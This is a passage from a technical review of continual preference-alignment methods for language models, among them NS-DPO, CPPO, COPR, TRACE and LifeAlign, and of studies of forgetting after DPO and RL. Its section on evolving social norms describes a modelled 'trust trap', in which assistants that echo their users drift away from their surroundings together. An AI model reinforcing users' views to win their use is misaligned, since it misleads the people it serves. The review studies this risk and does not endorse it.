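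Of these methods, only non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) weights judgements by their age. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to handle changing preferences.

| Method | What represents old preferences | What sets their weight | Does the weight fall with age? | What happens to a reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | All old rankings | How many there are | No | The larger side tends to win |
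| CPPO | The previous policy's behaviour on new prompts, and a reward model protected by MAS | Each response's probability and its newest reward score | No | Takes effect quickly if the reward model learns it |
| COPR | Stored pairs with fixed target shares | A multiplier for each old task | No | The old answer can still win if the pair is in the buffer |
| Sequential DPO | The latest checkpoint, used as the reference | Nothing explicit | Not in the ideal policy | Equal judgements cancel |
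| DPO with replay | Stored pairs | Their share of each batch | Only as more tasks divide that share | Depends on the weights of the two labels |
| SPO | Earlier policies | A coefficient for each earlier round | No, the oldest counts most | The old answer can still win |
| LifeAlign | Stored pairs and earlier updates | How badly the policy ranks each pair, and a fixed factor for overlapping updates | Only when the oldest pairs leave the buffer | Replay pushes back towards the old answer |
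| NS-DPO | All old rankings, with dates | A discount for each step of age | Yes | The new answer wins once the old label has lost enough weight |

### Discounting old judgements

NS-DPO starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards can change over time. Each ranked pair $i$ has a date $t_i$, and the aim is to learn what people prefer at the current step $T$. The loss is DPO's with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

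$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\Big).$$

The newest pairs have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pairs ten steps older have a weight of 0.35, and pairs thirty steps older have a weight of 0.04. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches ordinary DPO, which treats an outdated ranking as label noise.

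With $\beta = 1$, if the data contain one judgement preferring A and another, ten steps later, preferring B, the loss is lowest when the odds of B against A are $1/0.35\approx 2.9$ times those in the reference policy. In the running example, A's share falls from 0.40 to 0.19. Ordinary DPO on the same two judgements would leave it at 0.40.

Discounting also works when old judgements far outnumber new ones. Suppose people preferred A for 80 steps and then B for 20, with the same number of judgements in each step. B has 20% of the total weight without a discount, but about 64% with $\gamma = 0.95$.

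Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple class of policies, log-linear ones, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. They don't assume that preferences change smoothly. They assume only that the best parameters move by a total distance of at most $B_T$ over the whole period, and that the developer knows this number. They also need a minimum amount of data from every step. With $n$ ranked pairs and

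$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

the expected reward of the trained policy falls short of the best policy's by at most roughly $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving that bound takes 16 times as much data, whereas standard results for fixed preferences need only four times as much. Four times as much drift doubles the bound.

The formula for $\gamma$ is sensible because it gives a steeper discount when preferences change faster. In the team's synthetic experiment, with 8 parameters and 100 steps, the preferences moved a total distance of about 3.1, which gives $\gamma\approx 0.94$. Accuracy stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough estimate of the drift would have been enough there. The developer of a real chatbot has no obvious way to estimate the total drift $B_T$, even roughly.

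A sliding window, which drops all data older than a cutoff, eventually did about as well as NS-DPO if the window matched the period since preferences had settled. But it trained more slowly and was more sensitive to its setting.

### Tests of NS-DPO on language models

In their language model experiments, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets with simulated preference drift. They measured the share of test pairs, labelled with the newest preferences, that the model ranked correctly.

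- *Opinion surveys.* The labels moved gradually from the answers that people in the United States gave to questions on global issues to the answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60% and the undiscounted methods about 55%.
- *A change of reward model.* The labels on general instructions came from one reward model before a change point and from another after it. When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20%. With 70% or less reversed, it matched DPO.
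- *Helpfulness to safety.* The team relabelled prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with a helpfulness score for early data and a safety score for later data. With a gradual change NS-DPO led DPO by more than 10%.

Adding the date to each prompt was meant to let an ordinary DPO model learn how preferences changed over time, but it hardly helped on the opinion surveys.

These results show that discounting works when preferences drift in a known way. The sudden version of the helpfulness-to-safety test gave NS-DPO a large advantage, because the team set the discount using the change point:

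$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{\mathrm{cp}}}.$$

If the logarithm is natural, data from just before the change point $t_{\mathrm{cp}}$ have about 1% of the weight of the newest data, and older data have even less. The method was in effect given the time when people's preferences changed, while DPO was not. The opinion surveys and the change of reward model are fairer tests because both used a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.95.

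The formula for the gradual change also appears to contain a misprint. As written, it would switch the labels abruptly to safety at step 33, return them gradually to helpfulness by step 66 and then switch them abruptly to safety again.

None of these tests checks whether the model retained what it should have. That matters because the discount applies to every old pair, even if nobody has changed their mind about it. If a developer collected cooking preferences thirty steps ago and none since, $\gamma=0.9$ gives those preferences 4% of the weight of new data, although people may still like the same recipes. NS-DPO is therefore reasonable for replacing preferences but poor for adding new ones while keeping the old. It also needs all the old rankings and their dates, so a developer who has had to delete them can't use it. It is closer to a reweighted version of Iterated RLHF than to CPPO.

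### Revising only what changed

A more selective approach is to find the old preferences that no longer hold and change only those. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, propose a framework called TRACE for models whose developer has changed the written rules that raters follow. The paper lists several drawbacks of having people relabel the data under the new rules: the rules can be ambiguous, raters may drift in how they interpret them, and consistency falls as the work grows.

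According to a summary of *The Realignment Problem* on the website Paper Notes, TRACE instead has a stronger model sort the existing pairs into three groups. It inverts a pair if the new rules favour the answer people used to reject, punishes it if neither answer is acceptable, and retains it if the old ranking still holds. Training then combines a preference loss, a loss that makes unwanted answers less likely, and a KL penalty that protects the rest of the model's behaviour. In the running example, TRACE would turn "A over B" into "B over A", whereas COPR would keep the old target and NS-DPO would let its influence fade over time.

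TRACE distinguishes new preferences that replace old ones from those that add to them, which no discount rate on old preferences can do. However, the result depends on how well the stronger model understands the new rules. If the stronger model inverts a ranking that should have stayed, training will teach the model being trained the wrong preference. TRACE also needs explicit new rules, which rarely exist for public attitudes.

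*TEPA* (2026) studies the same problem in agents that write notes about a user into a memory and retrieve them later. When the user's preferences reversed, an agent that only added notes did much worse than an agent with no memory. Letting the latest note override earlier ones helped, but the best results came from checking new notes before using them and revoking old ones. An outdated note still matches the subject of the user's request, so the agent keeps retrieving it. COPR's buffer has the same weakness, since the method doesn't remove pairs for being out of date.

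Feedback after each action can also show that a preference has changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that never uses such feedback makes errors in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the user's preference switches only once. With two possible actions and one switch at a random moment in 1,000 rounds, the best such agent makes about 250 mistakes on average, while an agent that updates after its first error makes about one mistake per switch. The proof assumes a single user whose feedback always identifies the right action. Raters who disagree or answer carelessly would make the updating agent change its behaviour for no good reason.

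Another option is to leave the balance adjustable after training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) adds a small adapter that lets a developer change a model's alignment while it is in use, including the balance between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This makes it easier to change policy, but the developer still has to choose the new balance.

### Which preferences should win?

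A newer judgement is not always better, and it may not reflect a real change in preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

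Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by relying on fewer factors over time, while others varied at random. Models trained on the participants' choices also made 5% to 16% more errors for the less consistent people. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow people who have reflected and changed their view, but should ignore changes due to tiredness or inattention. You can't tell from a ranking alone which of these has happened. If the change is only noise, discounting older data makes the problem worse, because the model's behaviour then depends on fewer judgements. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a long history has the same total weight as about ten steps of new data.

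Even when a change is real, there are good reasons to follow it and good reasons to resist it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, make the case for following it. They model a population in which each person has an AI assistant. The assistant estimates the person's values with a moving average,

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t),$$

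where $V$ is the person's current values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate and $\lambda$ (unrelated to COPR's multiplier) is its learning rate. Old values fade from this estimate exactly as old rankings fade in NS-DPO, with $\gamma = 1-\lambda$. The assistant also pulls the person's values towards its estimate. If that pull is strong and doesn't adapt, people struggle to adjust when the world changes, a result that Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in.

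They also draw on a philosophical argument against freezing preferences. Some experiences change what a person values, and an assistant that holds people to their current values may keep them from having such experiences. But an assistant that closely follows its user's preferences isn't safe either. In the same model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so both can drift away from their surroundings together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. These results come from a mathematical model with assumed rates of influence, so they show how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

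The case for resisting change is strongest for commitments like harmlessness. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then collects a year of rankings that reward helpful answers, discounting older preferences will gradually remove the refusals, even if nobody decided they were a mistake. In Son and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF, preferences drifted from helpfulness to safety, so following the newest ones also made the model safer. If the drift ran the other way, the test would reward a method for dropping safety just as quickly. Son and colleagues say openly that they treat present preferences as the most important.

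*Beyond Static Models* raises the possibility of giving safety constraints priority over later preference updates. In NS-DPO, a developer could approximate this by setting $\gamma = 1$ for harmlessness rankings and a lower value for everything else, though Son and colleagues did not test this. The harder part would be deciding which rankings to protect. For example, advice about gatherings during a pandemic concerns safety, but it is also the kind of advice Zhang and colleagues wanted a model to update.

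## Do the gains hold beyond short benchmark sequences?

CPPO's main experiment had two stages and COPR's benchmarks had three. A developer who adds preferences every few months would reach ten stages within a few years, and losses that look harmless over two stages can add up. If the policy lost 2% of what remained of an old skill at each new stage, it would have lost about 18% of that skill after ten.

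A convincing test should use long sequences and run the tasks in several orders, because COPR's backward transfer ranged from −0.006 to −0.049 depending on the order. It should also use current models, since forgetting can change with model size. The rankings should carry real dates, so that shifts in opinion come from people and not from how a researcher split a dataset. The judge shouldn't be trained on the same rankings as the policy, or it may reward the policy for copying quirks in the data. Finally, other groups should repeat the test, because a team has more reason to tune its own method than its baselines.

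| Requirement | CPPO | COPR | COFS-DPO | LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | 3 tasks | 3 tasks | 2 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Task orders tried by its own team | 1 | 4, without baselines | 1 | 3 |
| Newest policy | Llama 7B | Llama 7B and three of similar size | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Real, dated preferences | No | No | No | No |
| Main judge | Trained on the same comparisons | Partly trained on the same datasets | Trained on the same comparisons | DeepSeek-V3, with a reference answer |
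| Runs by other groups | 2 | None found | None found | None found |

LifeAlign comes closest to answering this, but its policies date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. The other continual DPO papers don't answer it either. SPO's experiments had two rounds, φ-DPO used constructed pairs instead of human rankings, and NS-DPO simulated the dates in its language model tests.

Few datasets record when people stated their preferences, but the timing can matter. In a study of kidney allocation choices, Keswani and colleagues found that, for one group of participants, a model trained on a person's earlier answers got worse at predicting later ones in three of four settings, within about two weeks. *ProgressGym* (2024) covers a far longer period, with benchmarks on historical moral change and simple "lifelong" versions of RLHF and DPO as baselines. On its task of following values as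 they change, iterative DPO scored slightly higher than independent DPO (7.03 against 6.91), but iterative RLHF scored lower than independent RLHF (3.58 against 4.28). If "iterative" means continuing from the previous period's model, as the name suggests, carrying the model forward brought little benefit. The published results don't include CPPO or COPR.

### Later runs of CPPO and COPR

The 2026 survey *Beyond Static Models* still presents CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign as the main examples of continual alignment, but a search for later papers found only two from other groups that ran CPPO and none that ran COPR.

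In the fast-slow DPO paper, Qi and colleagues ran the heuristic version of CPPO on the original pair of Reddit tasks. CPPO's task 1 score rose during task 2 with both GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. This reproduces the CPPO paper's most distinctive result, but on the same data and with the same kind of judge. Plain sequential DPO scored higher than CPPO on both tasks with both models.

The second is *LifeAlign*, whose six-task sequence is much harder. Li and colleagues criticise the CPPO and COPR experiments for having too few tasks to capture real shifts in values. On Qwen, their re-implementation of CPPO finished with an average DeepSeek rating of 46.1, compared with 46.2 for EWC, 49.1 for replay and 57.0 for joint training on all six tasks. The paper reports an average of 39.7 for sequential fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting, but the six task scores it lists average 44.5. If the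 task scores are right, CPPO scored only about 1.5 points higher than unprotected fine-tuning.

CPPO also failed in different ways on different models. With Mistral 7B, it forgot nothing (backward transfer was 0.04) but finished 12.4 points behind replay because it learned the tasks less well to begin with. Its average score on the five earlier tasks, measured just after it learned each one, was about 42.9, against 60.8 for replay. With Llama 3.1 8B, it learned less than replay and also forgot more, with a backward transfer of −7.77 against −2.62.

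These results are bad for CPPO, but it's unclear how much of CPPO the re-implementation kept. Besides changing the thresholds, it may have replaced PPO with DPO, which doesn't generate the responses that CPPO's weights depend on. Li and colleagues also describe the original experiment as supervised fine-tuning on one half of a dataset and PPO on the other, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on both halves. A fair replication would run the published code on the six tasks.

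### How much is there to retain?

A retention method is only useful if training would otherwise damage earlier preferences. Bhandari and colleagues measured that damage in June 2026 by running sequential DPO with no protection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in turn, in both orders, using four datasets:

- HH-RLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness.
- HelpSteer2, with verbosity and coherence.
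- PKU-SafeRLHF, with harmlessness and helpfulness, where harmlessness gives a much stronger signal than in HH-RLHF.
- UltraFeedback, with instruction following and honesty.

Their main score is the reward margin, $\beta(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{base}})$ averaged over test pairs. This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, but with the original model as the fixed reference. On HH-RLHF the helpfulness margin rose to 0.731 after the helpfulness stage and fell to 0.228 after the harmlessness stage. With $\beta = 0.3$, a margin of 0.731 means that the odds of the preferred response are about 11 times those in the original model, and a margin of 0.228 means that they are about twice those in the original model.

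On UltraFeedback, each objective improved during training on the other. The instruction-following margin rose from 8.2 to 15.1 during honesty training, and the honesty margin rose from 5.3 to 13.1 during instruction-following training. Accuracy rose by less than 3 points in both cases, so most of the margin growth came from pairs the model already ranked correctly. Some of it may be the unlimited widening of gaps that the COPR paper criticises in DPO.

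#### Forgetting or a trade-off?

Harmlessness training reduced the model's helpfulness margin by about the same amount whether it came second (0.503) or first (0.508). When it came first, the model had no new helpfulness training to forget, which suggests an explanation for the fall other than forgetting.

The published margins allow the same check everywhere. Each objective has an effect on its own margin and on the other one when it is trained first. Adding the two effects predicts the final margin without any reference to order:

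| Dataset | Objective | Predicted by adding | Final margin when trained first | Final margin when trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
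| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

In every case, the sums are within about 27% of the actual margins. This roughly matches the formula for sequential DPO's ideal policy, which adds up the rewards from all stages. Training an objective first put it at a small disadvantage at most. The largest gap in final accuracy between training an objective last and training it first was 3.8 points (verbosity), although accuracy dropped by as much as 10.7 points between stages.

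Most of the drop on HH-RLHF that would count as forgetting under backward transfer therefore seems to come from the second objective. Joint training on both datasets might cause the same drop. It might also avoid it, because the datasets share almost no prompts, and a policy could in principle be forthcoming on one set and careful on the other. Bhandari and colleagues ran no joint training, so their results can't show which would happen.

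#### What happens to individual pairs

An average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Bhandari and colleagues therefore measured each test pair's margin, the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and the rejected response. After harmlessness training, the margin had grown for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs, even though the average margin had fallen. On UltraFeedback, it grew for about four fifths of the pairs.

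They also sorted the pairs by their margin after stage 1 and divided them into quarters. On HH-RLHF, when helpfulness came first, the quarter with the smallest margins lost nothing and the quarter with the largest margins lost 0.093 per token. On UltraFeedback, the quarter with the largest margins gained the most, 0.805 for instruction following and 1.027 for honesty.

This matters for replay because LifeAlign's loss gives less weight to the pairs that the policy has learned best, on the assumption that they need little protection. On HH-RLHF, those may be the pairs that lose most. COPR's squared penalty pulls a stored pair back towards its target from either side, so it would resist the gains seen on UltraFeedback, where the objectives are compatible, as well as the losses on HH-RLHF. Resisting the gains is desirable if they are only widening gaps, but not if they reflect better answers.

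#### Do the objectives pull against each other?

Some retention methods are based on the assumption that new training pushes the weights in a direction that undoes earlier training. LifeAlign halves the part of each update that overlaps with earlier updates. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that lies along protected directions, to reduce the alignment tax.

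The old and new gradients that Bhandari and colleagues measured were almost at right angles in all eight runs. At the most negative average cosine, −0.007, projecting out the old gradient would change the update by 0.7% of its length. If such a method helps on data like these, direct opposition between the two gradients is probably not the reason. (A method that protects a large space of old directions could remove much more.)

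However, the cosines don't show that the objectives are compatible. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin, including when it started from the original model.

A second diagnostic is even less informative. Bhandari and colleagues compared the adapter's movement in stage 2 with the stage 1 adapter itself and found the two almost exactly at right angles. But LoRA starts one of its two matrices at random values. With the usual initialisation, an adapter of rank 32 on 224 weight matrices has a length of $\sqrt{224\times 32/3}\approx 48.9$ before any training, and the reported lengths after stage 1 run from 48.8 to 49.4. The stage 1 adapter therefore consists mostly of its random starting values, and almost any movement would be at right angles to those. Bhandari and colleagues treat this measure only as supporting evidence.

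The study has other limits. It covers two stages and one model, trains only adapters, and reports one random seed, so a difference of a few points could be noise. It scores fixed responses by log-probability and doesn't evaluate text the model generates. It measures how much there is to retain but tests no retention method, so it doesn't show whether CPPO or COPR would retain it.

### What is known about forgetting after post-training

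Post-training is all the training a model gets after learning from raw text, including preference learning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 post-trained models with the checkpoints they came from on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A question counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, and the reverse counts as backward transfer. A model that loses 12 questions in 100 and gains 12 others keeps the same average score, but this method records both changes.

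Lucky guesses also produce such flips, so the researchers subtract the number expected by chance. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{post}}$, the expected share of flips from right to wrong is

$$\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}}).$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, chance accounts for $0.067\times 0.30 = 2$ points. A raw forgetting rate of 10% then becomes 8%. (The paper's own worked example gives about 6%, which doesn't match its formula.)

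Forgetting was low to moderate in most of the pipelines, and lower than the team expected from earlier continual learning papers. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. Models trained on a broad mix of data did better than models trained on narrow data, such as code alone. Some apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the requested format. One group of models, for instance, replied with the number itself instead of the option's letter.

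Only part of this carries over to sequences of preferences, because knowing a fact isn't the same as favouring one answer over another, and most of these models had gone through only one change of training. The benefit of broad data does support replay and retraining over narrow sequential updates. Harmon and colleagues also found that averaging a model's weights from before and after post-training didn't reliably reduce forgetting. COFS-DPO, which combines two adapters, may have the same problem, although it uses stored examples to search for the best weights for combining them, and the averaging experiments involved larger changes to the model.

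#### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tested general abilities such as common sense, knowledge, coding and instruction following. Because any method can learn more by forgetting more, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. GRPO improved on the new task with almost no loss in these general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by losing old abilities, most steeply in mathematics.

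They looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the method, and the best was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{new\ task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

In a toy image-classification problem it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language model experiments it explained 71%. To test causation in the toy problem, the researchers built supervised labels that solved the new task while staying as close as possible to the original model. Training on these labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning seems to have an advantage because it trains on responses the model already gives, which keeps the model close to the original. *Retaining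 by Doing* also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own samples.

This is the best support so far for CPPO's design. Its retention penalty approximates a KL divergence on new prompts, and CPPO trains on responses generated by its own policy. But a quantity that predicts forgetting across training methods isn't necessarily a good one to penalise. When Luo and colleagues added a uniform KL penalty on the current task, forgetting didn't fall and learning slowed.

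The implication is less favourable for DPO and COPR, because both learn from stored responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a similar loss that trains on preferred and rejected answers without a reference policy. On science questions, the model trained with SimPO forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. They didn't test DPO itself, whose reference policy might limit forgetting slightly. They also scored answers only as right or wrong, used only one new task, and measured forgetting of abilities that came from ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning. Nobody has run the same comparison on a series of human preference datasets.

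Newer evidence is mixed. *COPA* (2026), which trains a model against a changing series of attacks, reports that DPO caused more forgetting than GRPO, even with replay. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline with two consecutive DPO stages, the second for longer, more specialised work. In that pipeline, supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged general ability even with replay data, while DPO was much more robust. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model first learned new facts from raw text and then went through DPO. The DPO stage accounted for about a ninth of the total drop in performance on six general benchmarks. Half of the DPO training data was general preference data, and the paper doesn't isolate how much that helped.

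Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction following after reinforcement learning in the model pairs it examined. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting from supervised and reinforcement training, but the released models they compared also differed in data and scale. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO forget over a sequence of tasks. Its replay method outperformed a competing method that restricts parameter changes, and the lead grew with model size, reaching 10 points at 8 billion parameters.

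### Is a dedicated method worth it?

The answer depends mainly on how much old data the developer can keep.

When a developer still has all the data, retraining on it is hard to beat, and for DPO it can take little compute. Bhandari and colleagues trained each HH-RLHF stage on a single 48 GB GPU in about 281 steps. If ten such datasets arrived one at a time, retraining on everything after each arrival would take about 15,500 steps in total, which is still small by the standards of model training. PPO needs more compute because the policy has to generate responses throughout training, and training all the weights of a much larger model also needs more. Retraining also lets the developer remove rankings that no longer hold. In *LifeAlign*, joint training scored 57.0 on the DeepSeek rating and the dedicated continual method scored 57.4, so a good continual method can match joint training on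 six tasks but has not clearly beaten it.

When only a sample of the data is available, DPO with replay is the natural baseline, and dedicated methods have improved on it unevenly. LifeAlign's lead varied widely with the underlying model, and COPR's small lead disappeared when its multipliers were fixed at 1. Before adopting either, a developer could try changing how much weight replay gets and which pairs it favours. *COPA* reports much better results when replay concentrated on the pairs the model ranked least confidently, but the HH-RLHF quartiles suggest that pairs ranked confidently need protection too. Checking held-out pairs from both groups would show whether the confident ones need it.

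The case for a dedicated method is strongest when the developer has to delete the old data, which rules out retraining and replay. CPPO is meant for this setting, where the evidence is weakest. In the six-task comparison, CPPO and EWC both finished about 11 points below joint training, although the CPPO implementation may not have matched the original. LifeAlign doesn't test this setting because it stores old examples, and Li and colleagues leave a version without them to future work.

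Some developers need none of these methods. On UltraFeedback, plain sequential DPO raised scores on the earlier objective, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a model with a strong harmlessness preference kept its accuracy on that preference after helpfulness training. Developers can check whether there is a loss to prevent by training once without these methods and scoring a few hundred held-out pairs from each earlier dataset, which takes few resources. A short run that trains on all the same data together would show how much of any loss comes from the training order and how much from the objectives themselves.
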